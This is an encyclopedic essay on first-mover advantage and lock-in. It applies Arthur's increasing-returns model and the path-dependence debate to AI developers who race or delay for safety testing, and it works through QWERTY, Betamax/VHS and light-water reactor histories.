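# First-mover advantage and lock-in in transformative technology: does the fastest developer set the long-run course?

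## The claim, its steps and its terms

First-mover advantage is a benefit an actor gains by entering a market or deploying a technology before its rivals, rather than by being better than they are. In business, for example, the firm that opens a market may win customers who later find it troublesome to leave. A much stronger version of the idea concerns transformative technologies, which reshape production and power across whole societies, and above all advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to this version, whoever develops and deploys such a technology fastest can lock in long-run outcomes that are worse than other achievable ones, and developers who would prefer to be careful must match the pace or lose their influence over the result.

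The business doctrine has lost much of its support. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts that "be first" was the usual advice in the 1970s and early 1980s. Marvin Lieberman, whose 1988 survey with David Montgomery popularised the term, now says only that "being first is better in some circumstances". This does not settle the question for AI, because people who worry about a fast AI developer have in mind mechanisms that ordinary products lack. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Another is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that each advance hastens the next.

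Some definitions of AGI are stricter. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) requires AGI to perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour.

### Five steps that can fail separately

A fast developer deploys as soon as it can. A careful developer delays deployment to test or improve safety. With those two in place, the claim comes apart into five steps:

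1. Speed brings a lead.
2. The lead lasts or grows.
3. The leader's choices shape what everyone else gets.
4. Those choices become hard to reverse, and they are worse than an available alternative.
5. A careful developer cannot prevent this without matching the pace.

Harrow and Linden are two invented companies with equally able staff, equal money and equal computing power. They finish equally capable AI systems on the same day. Harrow releases its system that afternoon, while Linden tests for another six months before releasing. Those six months are Linden's safety tax, meaning the time, money or performance that a developer gives up for a safer system.

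Because Harrow and Linden are equal, any lasting difference between them comes from timing alone. Real data almost never offer such a clean comparison. Lieberman points out in *First Mover Advantage* (2010), an encyclopedia entry, that a pioneer may prosper because of the skills that enabled it to go first, and would perhaps have prospered from any starting position.

The easiest part of the claim to accept is that speed brings a lead. The example assumes this, since Harrow has users for six months while Linden has none. To keep that lead, Lieberman argues, a first mover needs at least one of four market conditions. Its technology is proprietary, it can seize scarce resources before others do, its customers find it hard to switch, or it benefits from network effects, which arise when users want the product that other users have. Harrow might guard its methods, buy up the available chips,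 or encourage clients to build their own software around its system. But Lieberman writes that seizing resources early seldom gives a firm a large advantage in practice, and that proprietary technology protects it poorly where progress is rapid, because rivals can overtake it.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its originator to others by sale, copying, publication, hiring or theft, works against all of them. If Harrow releases an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, Linden can study it the same evening. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes further benefits for late entrants: they can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until technical and market uncertainty has cleared, enter with a new technology when one appears, and profit from the pioneer's inertia. Linden could watch Harrow's first customers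 for six months and learn which uses go wrong, so its delay would set it back by less than six months' worth of progress.

A lasting lead doesn't necessarily give a developer control over anyone else. Harrow could serve most of the market while governments, rivals and its own customers went on deciding how people live and work. Two terms describe leads with greater reach. A decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let an actor achieve complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sytsma introduces the term decisive economic advantage for a regime in which economic feedback widens a leader's lead until the follower cannot restore the balance, at least within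 the time that matters strategically and without some large outside shock. Sytsma cautions that the capacity to dominate is distinct from the political intent to do so, and this applies equally to Bostrom's term.

The practical advice depends on the step about careful developers, which has the least direct support. A RAND newsletter on competition between the United States and China compares the race to AGI with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who cannot communicate must each decide whether to cooperate. Each country could hurry for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage, or both could judge that the risks of haste outweigh the benefit of arriving first. The fear makes most sense in a winner-take-all contest, where a small lead brings nearly the whole prize. If second place still brings a large share of the market and a say in the rules governments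 write, Linden can accept its six-month delay. If Linden skips the tests to keep up, it keeps its influence but gives up the practice that made that influence worth having. Anyone who urges a careful developer to race has to show that this exchange is a good one.

### What "fastest" can mean

"Fastest" has at least three meanings, and arguments about first movers often shift between them. A developer may be the first to invent a working technology, the first to deploy it, or the fastest to grow, meaning that it adds users, revenue, computing power or capability at the highest rate, whenever it started.

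Harrow and Linden tie on invention and Harrow is first to deploy, but either could grow faster. Suppose Harrow gains a million users a month and has six million when Linden releases its better-tested system, which then gains a million and a half a month. Twelve months later each has eighteen million users, and Linden leads from then on. A careful developer can therefore deploy last and still grow fastest.

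People tend to remember the companies that grew as the pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review observes that Apple did not really invent the personal computer, Pampers was not the first disposable nappy, and Microsoft bought its early operating system, DOS. Scholars have also had trouble with the label. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-Mover/Pioneer Strategies* (2012), note that a market strictly has one first mover, but that researchers often count several because firms may enter at about the same time. A firm may also count as a follower if the market is defined broadly, but as a first mover if its product is treated as a new market.

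Sytsma defines a first-mover advantage in AI as an initial, time-limited lead in capability, deployment or infrastructure. He tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI systems are, how widely their economies use them, and how much hardware they have to run them on. Separating these gaps is useful because a leader in one area may trail in another. For example, a laboratory with the best model may have few customers, and a country with many data centres may use them to run somebody else's model.

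The claim changes with the meaning of "fastest". If it means fastest to grow, it is nearly a truism that the fastest developer ends up ahead, and we can't conclude anything from that about whether testing is wise. The criticism of careful developers requires "fastest" to mean fastest to deploy, because they postpone deployment.

### Lock-in in a market and lock-in in the long run

"Lock-in" has two senses, each with its own literature. The economic sense begins with path dependence, where the final outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, contrasts such processes with those explained by current conditions alone. David, a founder of the field, applies the term "path dependence" to contingent, non-reversible processes in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000).

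Path dependence often comes from increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive to the next adopter as more people use it. Puffert distinguishes returns on the supply side, where producers learn to make the technology better or more cheaply, from returns on the demand side, where each user benefits from there being other users. Increasing returns can lead to market lock-in, where users stay with a technology because they would lose more than they gained by switching alone. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) found in a mathematical model that market shares can become fixed in this way, and that the outcome may be inefficient even though every individual chose rationally.

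Finnveden and colleagues define long-run lock-in as an event that significantly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of civilisation will turn out in the long run. There must be notable uncertainty before the event, and far fewer possibilities must keep a non-trivial probability after it. Human extinction qualifies, as would the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it made worldwide coordination permanently infeasible. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They use the term for periods of at least millions of years.

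This definition does not mention anyone being unable to leave. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had described lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future being almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires deciding who has which options, which is awkward when some of the actors were designed to dislike change. They concede that their own version does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument.

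The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls that definition of lock-in the best he knows but still prefers to avoid the term. "Lock-in" suggests that there is no way out, but in some of the cases that concern him most, the people in power could change course at any time and never do. A locked-in society can also keep changing. If either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence, its system of government might change greatly over the centuries, but which country had prevailed could still matter enormously. And since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker dependence on the past. MacAskill instead uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have failed to occur, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's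 lifetime, and predictably change the expected value of the future.

Lock-in can occur in either sense without the other. If no business can afford to leave Harrow's software for ten years, but they all leave when a new kind of system appears, the market lock-in is severe but has no effect on the long run. If Harrow instead goes bankrupt in its third year, but every later developer has copied its method of giving AI systems their goals and nobody ever replaces that method, Harrow has set the long-run course even though its customers left easily.

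A history of products that users could not leave is evidence about switching costs, usually over years or decades, but it cannot establish that an early choice will outlast every later technology, government and generation. That conclusion needs a further argument, such as MacAskill's suggestion that leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty. Likewise, proof that customers switch AI providers every month would not show that long-run lock-in is impossible.

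Neither sense says that the outcome is bad. A society might lock in basic human rights. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, economists sceptical of much of the literature, separate three situations that writers on the subject often run together:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice is costly to leave and does no harm. Their example is a person who once parted his hair on the left and has done so ever since.
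- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it.
- In third-degree path dependence, there was a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome, and people missed it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only missed opportunities of this last sort as real inefficiency, and they find such cases very hard to demonstrate. They argue that keeping an existing technology is not a mistake if switching would cost more than it gains. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor for new and unproven products, and that lock-in may be interesting precisely because it can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth.

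Their dispute bears directly on Linden's six months. Suppose that both systems have the same hidden flaw, that Linden's tests would find it, and that Harrow's release spreads it so widely that removing it becomes impractical. Neither company knew of the flaw on release day, but a feasible test would have revealed it, and Harrow declined to run one. The claim depends on this kind of case. If no feasible test would have found the flaw, the outcome is merely regrettable, and delay would not have helped.

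### Three positions

The main disagreement is over whether early leads in AI compound or erode. On the compounding view, which MacAskill holds for countries and alliances, an intelligence explosion would make capability grow faster than exponentially, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. Suppose Linden follows the same curve as Harrow, six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, Harrow is always twice as capable as Linden. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes Harrow 64 times as capable.

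Sytsma traces the eroding view to the economics of technological change. On this view, rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources until they catch up, and the only real uncertainty is how long they take.

Sytsma argues that the answer depends on whether feedback is faster than diffusion, which he examines with an economic model. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument years earlier, in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the changes took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

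## Models of how early adoption decides a market

To judge whether AI is exceptional, we need to know how early leads affect competition in ordinary markets. The standard model is W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), first issued in 1983 by IIASA, an Austrian research institute. The mathematics can be done by hand, and a small addition to it shows how much a head start helps.

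### Two technologies, two kinds of customer

In Arthur's model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Customers arrive one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, so nobody can wait. Each customer picks whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment and keeps that version, so they don't benefit from later improvements. Half the customers are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. An outside observer knows all this except the order of arrival, which looks like a series of coin tosses. The "small events" of Arthur's title are the events that determine this order.

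Payoffs rise with past adoptions, because users gain experience with a technology and its makers build what they learn into better versions. Suppose A already has *m* users and B has *n*. An R-type gets *a + rm* from A and *b + rn* from B, where *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is what each earlier adopter adds. The R-type abandons A once *b + rn* exceeds *a + rm*, which rearranges to:

*n − m > (a − b)/r*

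An S-type gets *c + sm* from A and *d + sn* from B, with *d* larger than *c*, and by the same steps abandons B once:

*m − n > (d − c)/s*

Each threshold is the lead at which customers give up the technology they naturally prefer, and it equals the strength of that preference divided by the strength of increasing returns. The lead needed to win customers over is therefore larger when their tastes are firm and smaller when they gain a lot from other people's adoption.

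Once A's lead passes the S-types' threshold, both types choose A, so every new customer widens the lead. The same happens for B if its lead passes the R-types' threshold. Between the two thresholds the lead moves at random, and Arthur shows that with an endless supply of customers it is certain to cross one eventually. An observer can therefore predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one.

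### What a head start is worth

Let A be Harrow's system and B be Linden's, which goes on sale six months after A. Before anyone has adopted either system, an R-type values A at 20 and B at 10, while an S-type values A at 10 and B at 20. Each earlier adopter of a system adds 1 to its value for both types, and a customer who is indifferent chooses the system with more adopters. Both thresholds are therefore a lead of 10 adopters. Four customers arrive while Linden is still testing B, and all four adopt A because B is not yet on sale.

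Once both systems are on sale, the next customer is as likely to narrow Harrow's lead as to widen it. The expected lead therefore stays at 4 until the market locks, which happens when either company is 10 ahead. If Harrow's chance of winning is *p*, then:

*10p − 10(1 − p) = 4*

This gives *p* = 14/20, or 70%. The market stays open for some time, since on average another 84 customers choose before it locks.

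Harrow's advantage shrinks quickly if the tests make Linden's system better. If S-types now value Linden's system at 30, Harrow needs a lead of 20 to win them over, while Linden still needs a lead of only 10, so Harrow's chance falls to 14/30, or 47%. If instead every customer, of either type, values Linden's system 4 points more than before, Harrow's threshold rises to 14, Linden's falls to 6, and the odds are even. In this example, one point of quality offsets a lead of one customer. Quality counts for more when increasing returns are weaker. If each earlier adopter adds only 0.1 points, those 4 points of quality offset a lead of 40 customers.

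The 70% also assumes that customers are evenly split between the two types. Arthur notes that if the numbers are unequal, the lead drifts in one direction instead of wandering. If 60% of arriving customers are S-types and the thresholds are back at 10, Harrow's head start of four gives it only about a 9% chance of winning the market.

However, Linden's six-month delay could lose it the market if customers arrive quickly. If ten customers arrive during the tests instead of four, and the tests add nothing that customers value, even S-types choose Harrow on the day Linden opens. The harm from a delay depends on how many customers commit in the meantime, not on its length alone.

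A subsidy has more effect on the result when it comes early. While the market is open, a subsidy worth one point to each Linden customer lowers Harrow's chance of winning by five percentage points. Once Harrow is 50 customers ahead, an S-type gets 40 points more from Harrow than from Linden, and the same subsidy changes no one's choice. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the outset. He warns that rescuing a technology that has fallen behind is a "razor-edge" policy, because a small subsidy fails and a large one can drive out the leader.

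### When early leads fade

Without increasing returns, the head start loses its importance. Under constant returns, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B, however many people have chosen before them. The gap in sales between A and B still fluctuates, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of customers. After 10,000 customers a typical gap is about 100, which means market shares of 50.5% and 49.5%, so four early sales have no visible effect.

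Under diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. If A gets too far ahead, R-types switch to B, so crossing the thresholds that trapped the market before now moves it back towards the middle. Market shares again converge on half each, whatever order adopters arrive in.

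Increasing returns do not guarantee a single winner. Arthur finds that if the gains from experience run out and each technology's payoff levels off, conditions come to resemble constant returns and two technologies can share the market. If firms in an industry learn a great deal from their first thousand customers and little from the next million, an early lead may never become locked in. Learning from users can therefore lock in an AI developer's lead only if it continues long enough, and stays private enough, to overcome differences in what customers want.

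### Sensible choices and a worse result

Arthur uses a second example, this time with only one type of customer, to show how a market can end up with the wrong technology. Liebowitz and Margolis reprint it in their critique. The payoffs run as follows:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
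| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

A is worth 10 to the first customer and B is worth 4, so the first customer chooses A. For the eleventh customer, A is worth 11 and B is still worth 4 because nobody has used it. After a hundred customers have chosen A, it is worth 20 to the next one, and B is still worth 4. If the same hundred people had chosen B, it would now be worth 34. The market ends up with the technology that is worse at scale, even though every customer chose the better option available.

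Because all the customers are alike, the order in which they arrive makes no difference, and B loses every time. A wins because it is better when both are new, not because it was released earlier. A developer whose system improves slowly with use could therefore lose this market without having delayed its release.

### Users who wait and owners who pay

Arthur deliberately simplified his model by assuming that customers cannot wait, that they do not care what later customers choose, and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Other economists dropped these assumptions.

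Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) shows how waiting can keep firms on an old standard. Suppose two firms use the old standard and a better one appears. Each would gain if both switched, but a firm that switched alone would lose its compatibility with the other. If both know that they have the same preferences, they switch. If neither knows how keen the other is, a very keen firm takes the risk of switching first, while a moderately keen firm waits, ready to follow. Two moderately keen firms therefore both wait and stay on the old standard, even though both would gain from switching together.

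Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied markets where an old technology already has users and the move to a new one must be gradual. The first people to switch suffer most from incompatibility, since they have few others to connect with. This can hold back a worthwhile change, a failure Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. The opposite failure, excess momentum, can occur because people who switch leave users of the old technology stranded. Farrell and Saloner also showed that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. This would be an inexpensive tactic for Harrow if it could time the cut for the week of Linden's release. Linden could respond with a product preannouncement, another tactic they studied, by describing its system before it is ready to sell in the hope that customers wait.

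Ownership also changes the outcome. In Arthur's table, an owner of B could match what A offers by paying the first ten adopters 6 points each and the next ten 3 points each. After that, B needs at most a tiny subsidy, since its twenty-first user gets 10 points, the same as from an unused A. These subsidies total 90 points. The owner could recover them by charging about 1.3 points to each of the last seventy of a hundred adopters, all of whom are at least 3 points better off with B before the charge.

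Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled such owners, whom they call sponsors. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, have early and late buyers choose between two incompatible technologies, each of which is more valuable the more buyers it has in total. A sponsor will take losses at first in the hope of profiting once its technology has won. They reach different results for different patterns of ownership:

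- If neither technology has a sponsor, the one that is better today has the advantage and will probably dominate.
- If only one has a sponsor, that one has the advantage and may win even if it is inferior.
- If both have sponsors, the advantage goes to the one that will be better tomorrow.

The case with two sponsors is the most encouraging for a careful developer. Early buyers care which technology late buyers will join, and the owner with the stronger future product is well placed to win those late buyers. Linden could therefore trail at first and still win, if it can cover its early losses and buyers believe its system will be the better one. Without investors, Linden would be like the technology with no sponsor, and could lose to a worse product. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested a version of the game in the laboratory and found mixed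 evidence that buyers and sellers behave this way.

### Could anyone have known better?

Liebowitz and Margolis base their case against harmful lock-in on the power of owners. They count path dependence as a market failure only when it involves an avoidable error, which they call third-degree path dependence. They conclude that Arthur's table shows such an error only under very restrictive conditions.

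Whether choosing A is an avoidable error depends on who knows the numbers in the table. If nobody does, customers who choose A are making the best decision they can, and the outcome is regrettable but not a failure. If everybody does, Liebowitz and Margolis argue, customers will foresee that B is better for a large market and choose it. An avoidable error requires an unusual situation in which customers know only their own next payoff, while somebody else knows that B is better and fails to make money from it.

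They test this on two readings of the table. On one reading, every user's payoff keeps rising as others join, as with a telephone network. Everyone choosing B is then an equilibrium, as Liebowitz and Margolis say, but so is everyone choosing A. If a hundred people use A and get 20 each, a person who moves alone to B gets about 4, so knowing the full table does not by itself move anyone. David describes this as the typical coordination trap, where people stay put although they would be happier elsewhere if everybody else moved too.

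Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis that he meant payoffs in his model to depend only on how many people adopted earlier. They reply that nobody would then want to go first, since every customer gains by waiting. Arthur's model avoids this problem only because its customers must choose when their old machines break down. The objection is stronger for products that people can postpone buying, where the model must include something to start adoption.

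Liebowitz and Margolis propose that ownership helps the better technology win, and they use land to explain how. Firms benefit from having other firms nearby, so a new town has trouble attracting its first employer. A landowner can offer that employer cheap rent and recover the cost from the firms that follow. If two towns compete, the owner of the one that would create more wealth in the end can afford the larger subsidy. Patents and copyrights let the owner of a technology subsidize early adopters in the same way. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the better technology has an edge even if it starts behind, because promoting it is more profitable.

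Arthur had considered a remedy of this kind in 1983 and thought it only partly effective. The law could give pioneers a right to compensation from later users, but latecomers can easily work around a right that covers one narrow design, and a right that covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, discourages others from exploring that technology. He also saw difficulties with public funding, since officials may misjudge which neglected technology deserves it.

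The ownership argument also has a limit that matters for safety, because a sponsor can recover its early losses only from people who will pay for what makes its product better. Linden can charge for tests that prevent crashes that annoy its customers, but if the tests prevent harm to strangers, the customers have little reason to pay. Harrow's cheaper and earlier system may then win even though everyone involved knows the facts. Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly ask what feasible arrangement would have done better. A landowner's subsidy would not, but liability law or compulsory testing might.

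David objects that their classification leaves out this kind of public remedy. They borrow their test of whether an error is "remediable" from the economist Oliver Williamson, but he distinguished remedies that private parties can arrange from those that need public authority. David grants that state intervention may cost more than it is worth, but that does not make it impossible.

David's other main criticism is of how Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of leaving a lock-in. They count a present-day lock-in as serious only if people would gain from leaving it after paying every cost of the move. David finds it unsurprising that such cases are rare, since rational people would already have left. But he argues that the cost of the move may itself be the result of an earlier decision that could have gone differently. His example is the software that was going to malfunction in the year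 2000. Repairing it counted as productive work, yet part of the bill was a deferred cost of earlier choices about how to store dates. On this view, people in a terrible equilibrium usually patch it, and the patches hide how much the original choice cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis allow for avoidable errors in the past, so the two sides are closer on this point than David suggests. They still disagree about what anyone can know about how a rejected technology would have developed. Arthur holds that a technology's quality depends partly on how much it has been used, so the rejected one might have become the better of the two. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that nobody can refute such a claim, or give a real example of it, because it depends on discoveries that no one made. The same difficulty applies fully to an AI system that its developer never released.

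David also argues, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. David (2005) distinguishes it from "QWERTY-effects", his name for inefficient lock-in, after the typewriter keyboard whose history the two sides dispute. Even when two technologies are equally good, which company wins can matter a great deal to owners, workers and later innovators. People who worry about a fast AI developer may be more concerned with this than with the quality of the product.

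David uses "lock-in" to mean only that a market has entered a region it cannot leave without an outside shock. Microwave transmission was one such shock. Introduced in the 1950s, it undermined the regulations that had governed American telephone service, and the break-up of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, eventually followed. David warns against concluding that every locked-in market eventually escapes, since such shocks do not reach all parts of an economy at once. How often they arrive, and how often the better technology loses in the first place, are empirical questions. Arthur wrote in 1983 that it remained to be shown whether his results applied to any part of the actual economy, and Liebowitz and Margolis, who agree with him on little else, also treat the matter as empirical.

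## Case histories of early leaders

Economists and historians have argued for decades over a few famous technologies, partly to find out whether real markets behave as Arthur's model predicts. The five cases here are a keyboard, a videotape format, a reactor design, a weapon and a national economy. The questions for each are whether the winner was first, whether its lead lasted, whether it was worse than an available rival, and whether anyone could reverse the result.

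### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known story of harmful lock-in concerns the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer and, by David's count, the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. His machine's metal bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and he spent six years improving it, rearranging the letters to reduce jams. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture. Sholes was far from the first inventor, but Remington was first to the American market, where the second typewriter arrived only in 1879.

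Remington's early lead was tiny. Its typewriter cost $125, the business nearly went bankrupt in 1878, and the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold machines that could not jam in the same way. Some used a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

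David attributes the change to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and developed on Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and beginners wanted to learn the layout that most offices owned, so each group's choices reinforced the other's. It also became cheaper to rearrange a machine's keys than to retrain a typist, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David concludes that the industry standardised too early on "the wrong system".

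The word "wrong" depends on a comparison with the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David relied on wartime US Navy experiments, which supposedly showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. Several national libraries could not produce the Navy's report for Liebowitz and Margolis, who eventually found a copy with an organisation of Dvorak supporters in Vermont. They describe its contents in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996).

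The Navy retrained fourteen of its typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 words a minute to 56. Another eighteen typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%, starting from 29 words a minute. But the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of their early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. A comparable QWERTY figure would therefore be about 50% or more, much closer to Dvorak's 75%.

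The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group, and the Dvorak typists started out much slower than their measured dexterity suggested, so almost any training might have helped them. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and held the patent on the keyboard. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, later reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment personally.

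Strong ran the other important test, for the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys equipment for the US government. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the GSA announced its experiment in January 1956 and decided within months to stay with QWERTY.

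Strong's test had only twenty typists, and Dvorak's supporters regard Strong as biased against new keyboards. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports their complaint that Liebowitz and Margolis slanted the facts too. More importantly, Strong tested whether experienced QWERTY typists should switch, not which layout is better for beginners, who have no habits to unlearn. Dvorak's own studies of beginners didn't settle that question because they compared pupils of different ages in different schools.

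Later trials point to a small difference. Six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of practice than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists who switched to Dvorak had reached only 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither trial had a comparison group that received the same extra practice on QWERTY. Three ergonomic studies found Dvorak faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. That is a fair verdict on the large advantage that made the story famous, but a gain of a few per cent could still matter to someone who has yet to learn to type and will type all day.

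Liebowitz and Margolis also ask why employers would refuse an investment that, on the Navy's figures, repaid itself at least 23 times a year. David's partial answer was that an employer who pays for training loses the benefit when the typist takes another job. This could explain why firms ignored a slow return, but not why they ignored training that paid for itself in ten days, since even a typist who left after a month would have covered the cost.

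The historical record also casts doubt on the idea that QWERTY won because nobody tested the alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis found reports of many typing contests, whereas the popular version credits QWERTY's success to a single one, held in Cincinnati in July 1888. In that version, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, the only touch typist of his day, happened to use a Remington. McGurrin won another contest in New York a few weeks later at 95.8 words a minute, only just ahead of May Orr at 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

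None of this shows that QWERTY's success was inevitable. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to examine the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for David's and Arthur's view that specific historical circumstances shaped its course. A sequence of accidents may have determined which layout prevailed among others of nearly equal merit. That would be path dependence that did little harm, and this explanation fits the evidence better than either side's strongest claims.

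Switching away from QWERTY is now technically trivial. David noted that Apple had already built a switch into its IIc computer that changed the keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, but he doubted that many owners would use it. QWERTY has outlasted both the jamming typebars that led to its design and the typewriter itself, so it is a strong example of persistence, though a poor example of lock-in causing serious damage.

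### Betamax and VHS

Sony's Betamax went on sale in Japan in spring 1975 as the first compact, reliable and fairly cheap home video recorder. The smaller Victor Company of Japan (JVC) released an incompatible rival, VHS, in October 1976. Because VHS entered the market later, its victory can't be an example of first-mover advantage, though people sometimes cite it as another bad product that won by luck.

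*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Beta's share of combined Beta and VHS output fell from 61% in 1976 to 56% in 1977, 40% in 1978, 20% in 1984 and 0.3% in 1988. Beta's output rose every year until 1984, from 20,000 machines to six million, but VHS output grew faster.

Sony lost much of its advantage while recruiting allies. It had begun preparing its factories by autumn 1974, before it asked other companies to adopt the format, and any later design change meant expensive changes to its equipment. RCA, the American electronics firm, had tested 200 recorders of its own with customers and decided that a successful machine needed at least two hours of playing time, but Betamax had only one. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it considered the machine unfinished. Sony was also unwilling to build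 recorders for other firms to sell under their own names. JVC offered to do so, and let its partners help improve the format. By the end of 1976 it had recruited Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and its much larger parent, Matsushita.

Matsushita then won over RCA, which wanted a machine that could record a whole football game. Seventy Matsushita engineers doubled the playing time to four hours in two months, with some loss of picture quality. Sony did not offer a longer time until March 1979. By 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 machines a month and the Beta group 65,000.

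Cusumano and colleagues conclude that these decisions, rather than chance, gave VHS its lead. Increasing returns became important later, with films on tape. Sony held its lead when buyers still gained little from having the same format as their neighbours, since three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no recorded tapes. Rentals and sales of recorded tapes grew rapidly between 1982 and 1986, when VHS was already far ahead, and shops then had good reason to stock the more common format.

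The size of the market also reduced the value of Sony's head start. By the end of 1977, manufacturers had made 619,000 Beta machines and 449,000 VHS machines. VHS erased that gap in 1978 alone, when its production exceeded Beta's by 284,000. All the recorders made by the end of 1977 were about 1.3% of the total made by 1984. In a market that grows this fast, nearly all eventual buyers have yet to choose when the pioneer's lead looks most impressive.

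VHS was not clearly the worse product. Cusumano and colleagues report that its picture was no better than Beta's and may have been slightly worse, but its longer playing time mattered to many buyers, and neither format kept an advantage in features or price for long. Sony had great technical skill and introduced most of the new features first, but it could not reverse VHS's victory. Digital discs later displaced videotape, including VHS.

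JVC also shared its technology so openly that it earned little on its investment, according to a teaching case from New York University's Stern School of Business. That openness made VHS the standard but left JVC with less control over it.

### Light-water nuclear reactors

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Others use heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, or blocks of graphite cooled by gas. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argues that light water owed its dominance to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on its development. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water had become entrenched.

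The light-water reactor's link with the Navy is well established. NREL, an American government energy laboratory, describes the commercial version as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran that programme, also oversaw the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts that his team's quickest option was to adapt a reactor design intended for the aircraft carrier *Enterprise*. The plant was running less than four years after construction began.

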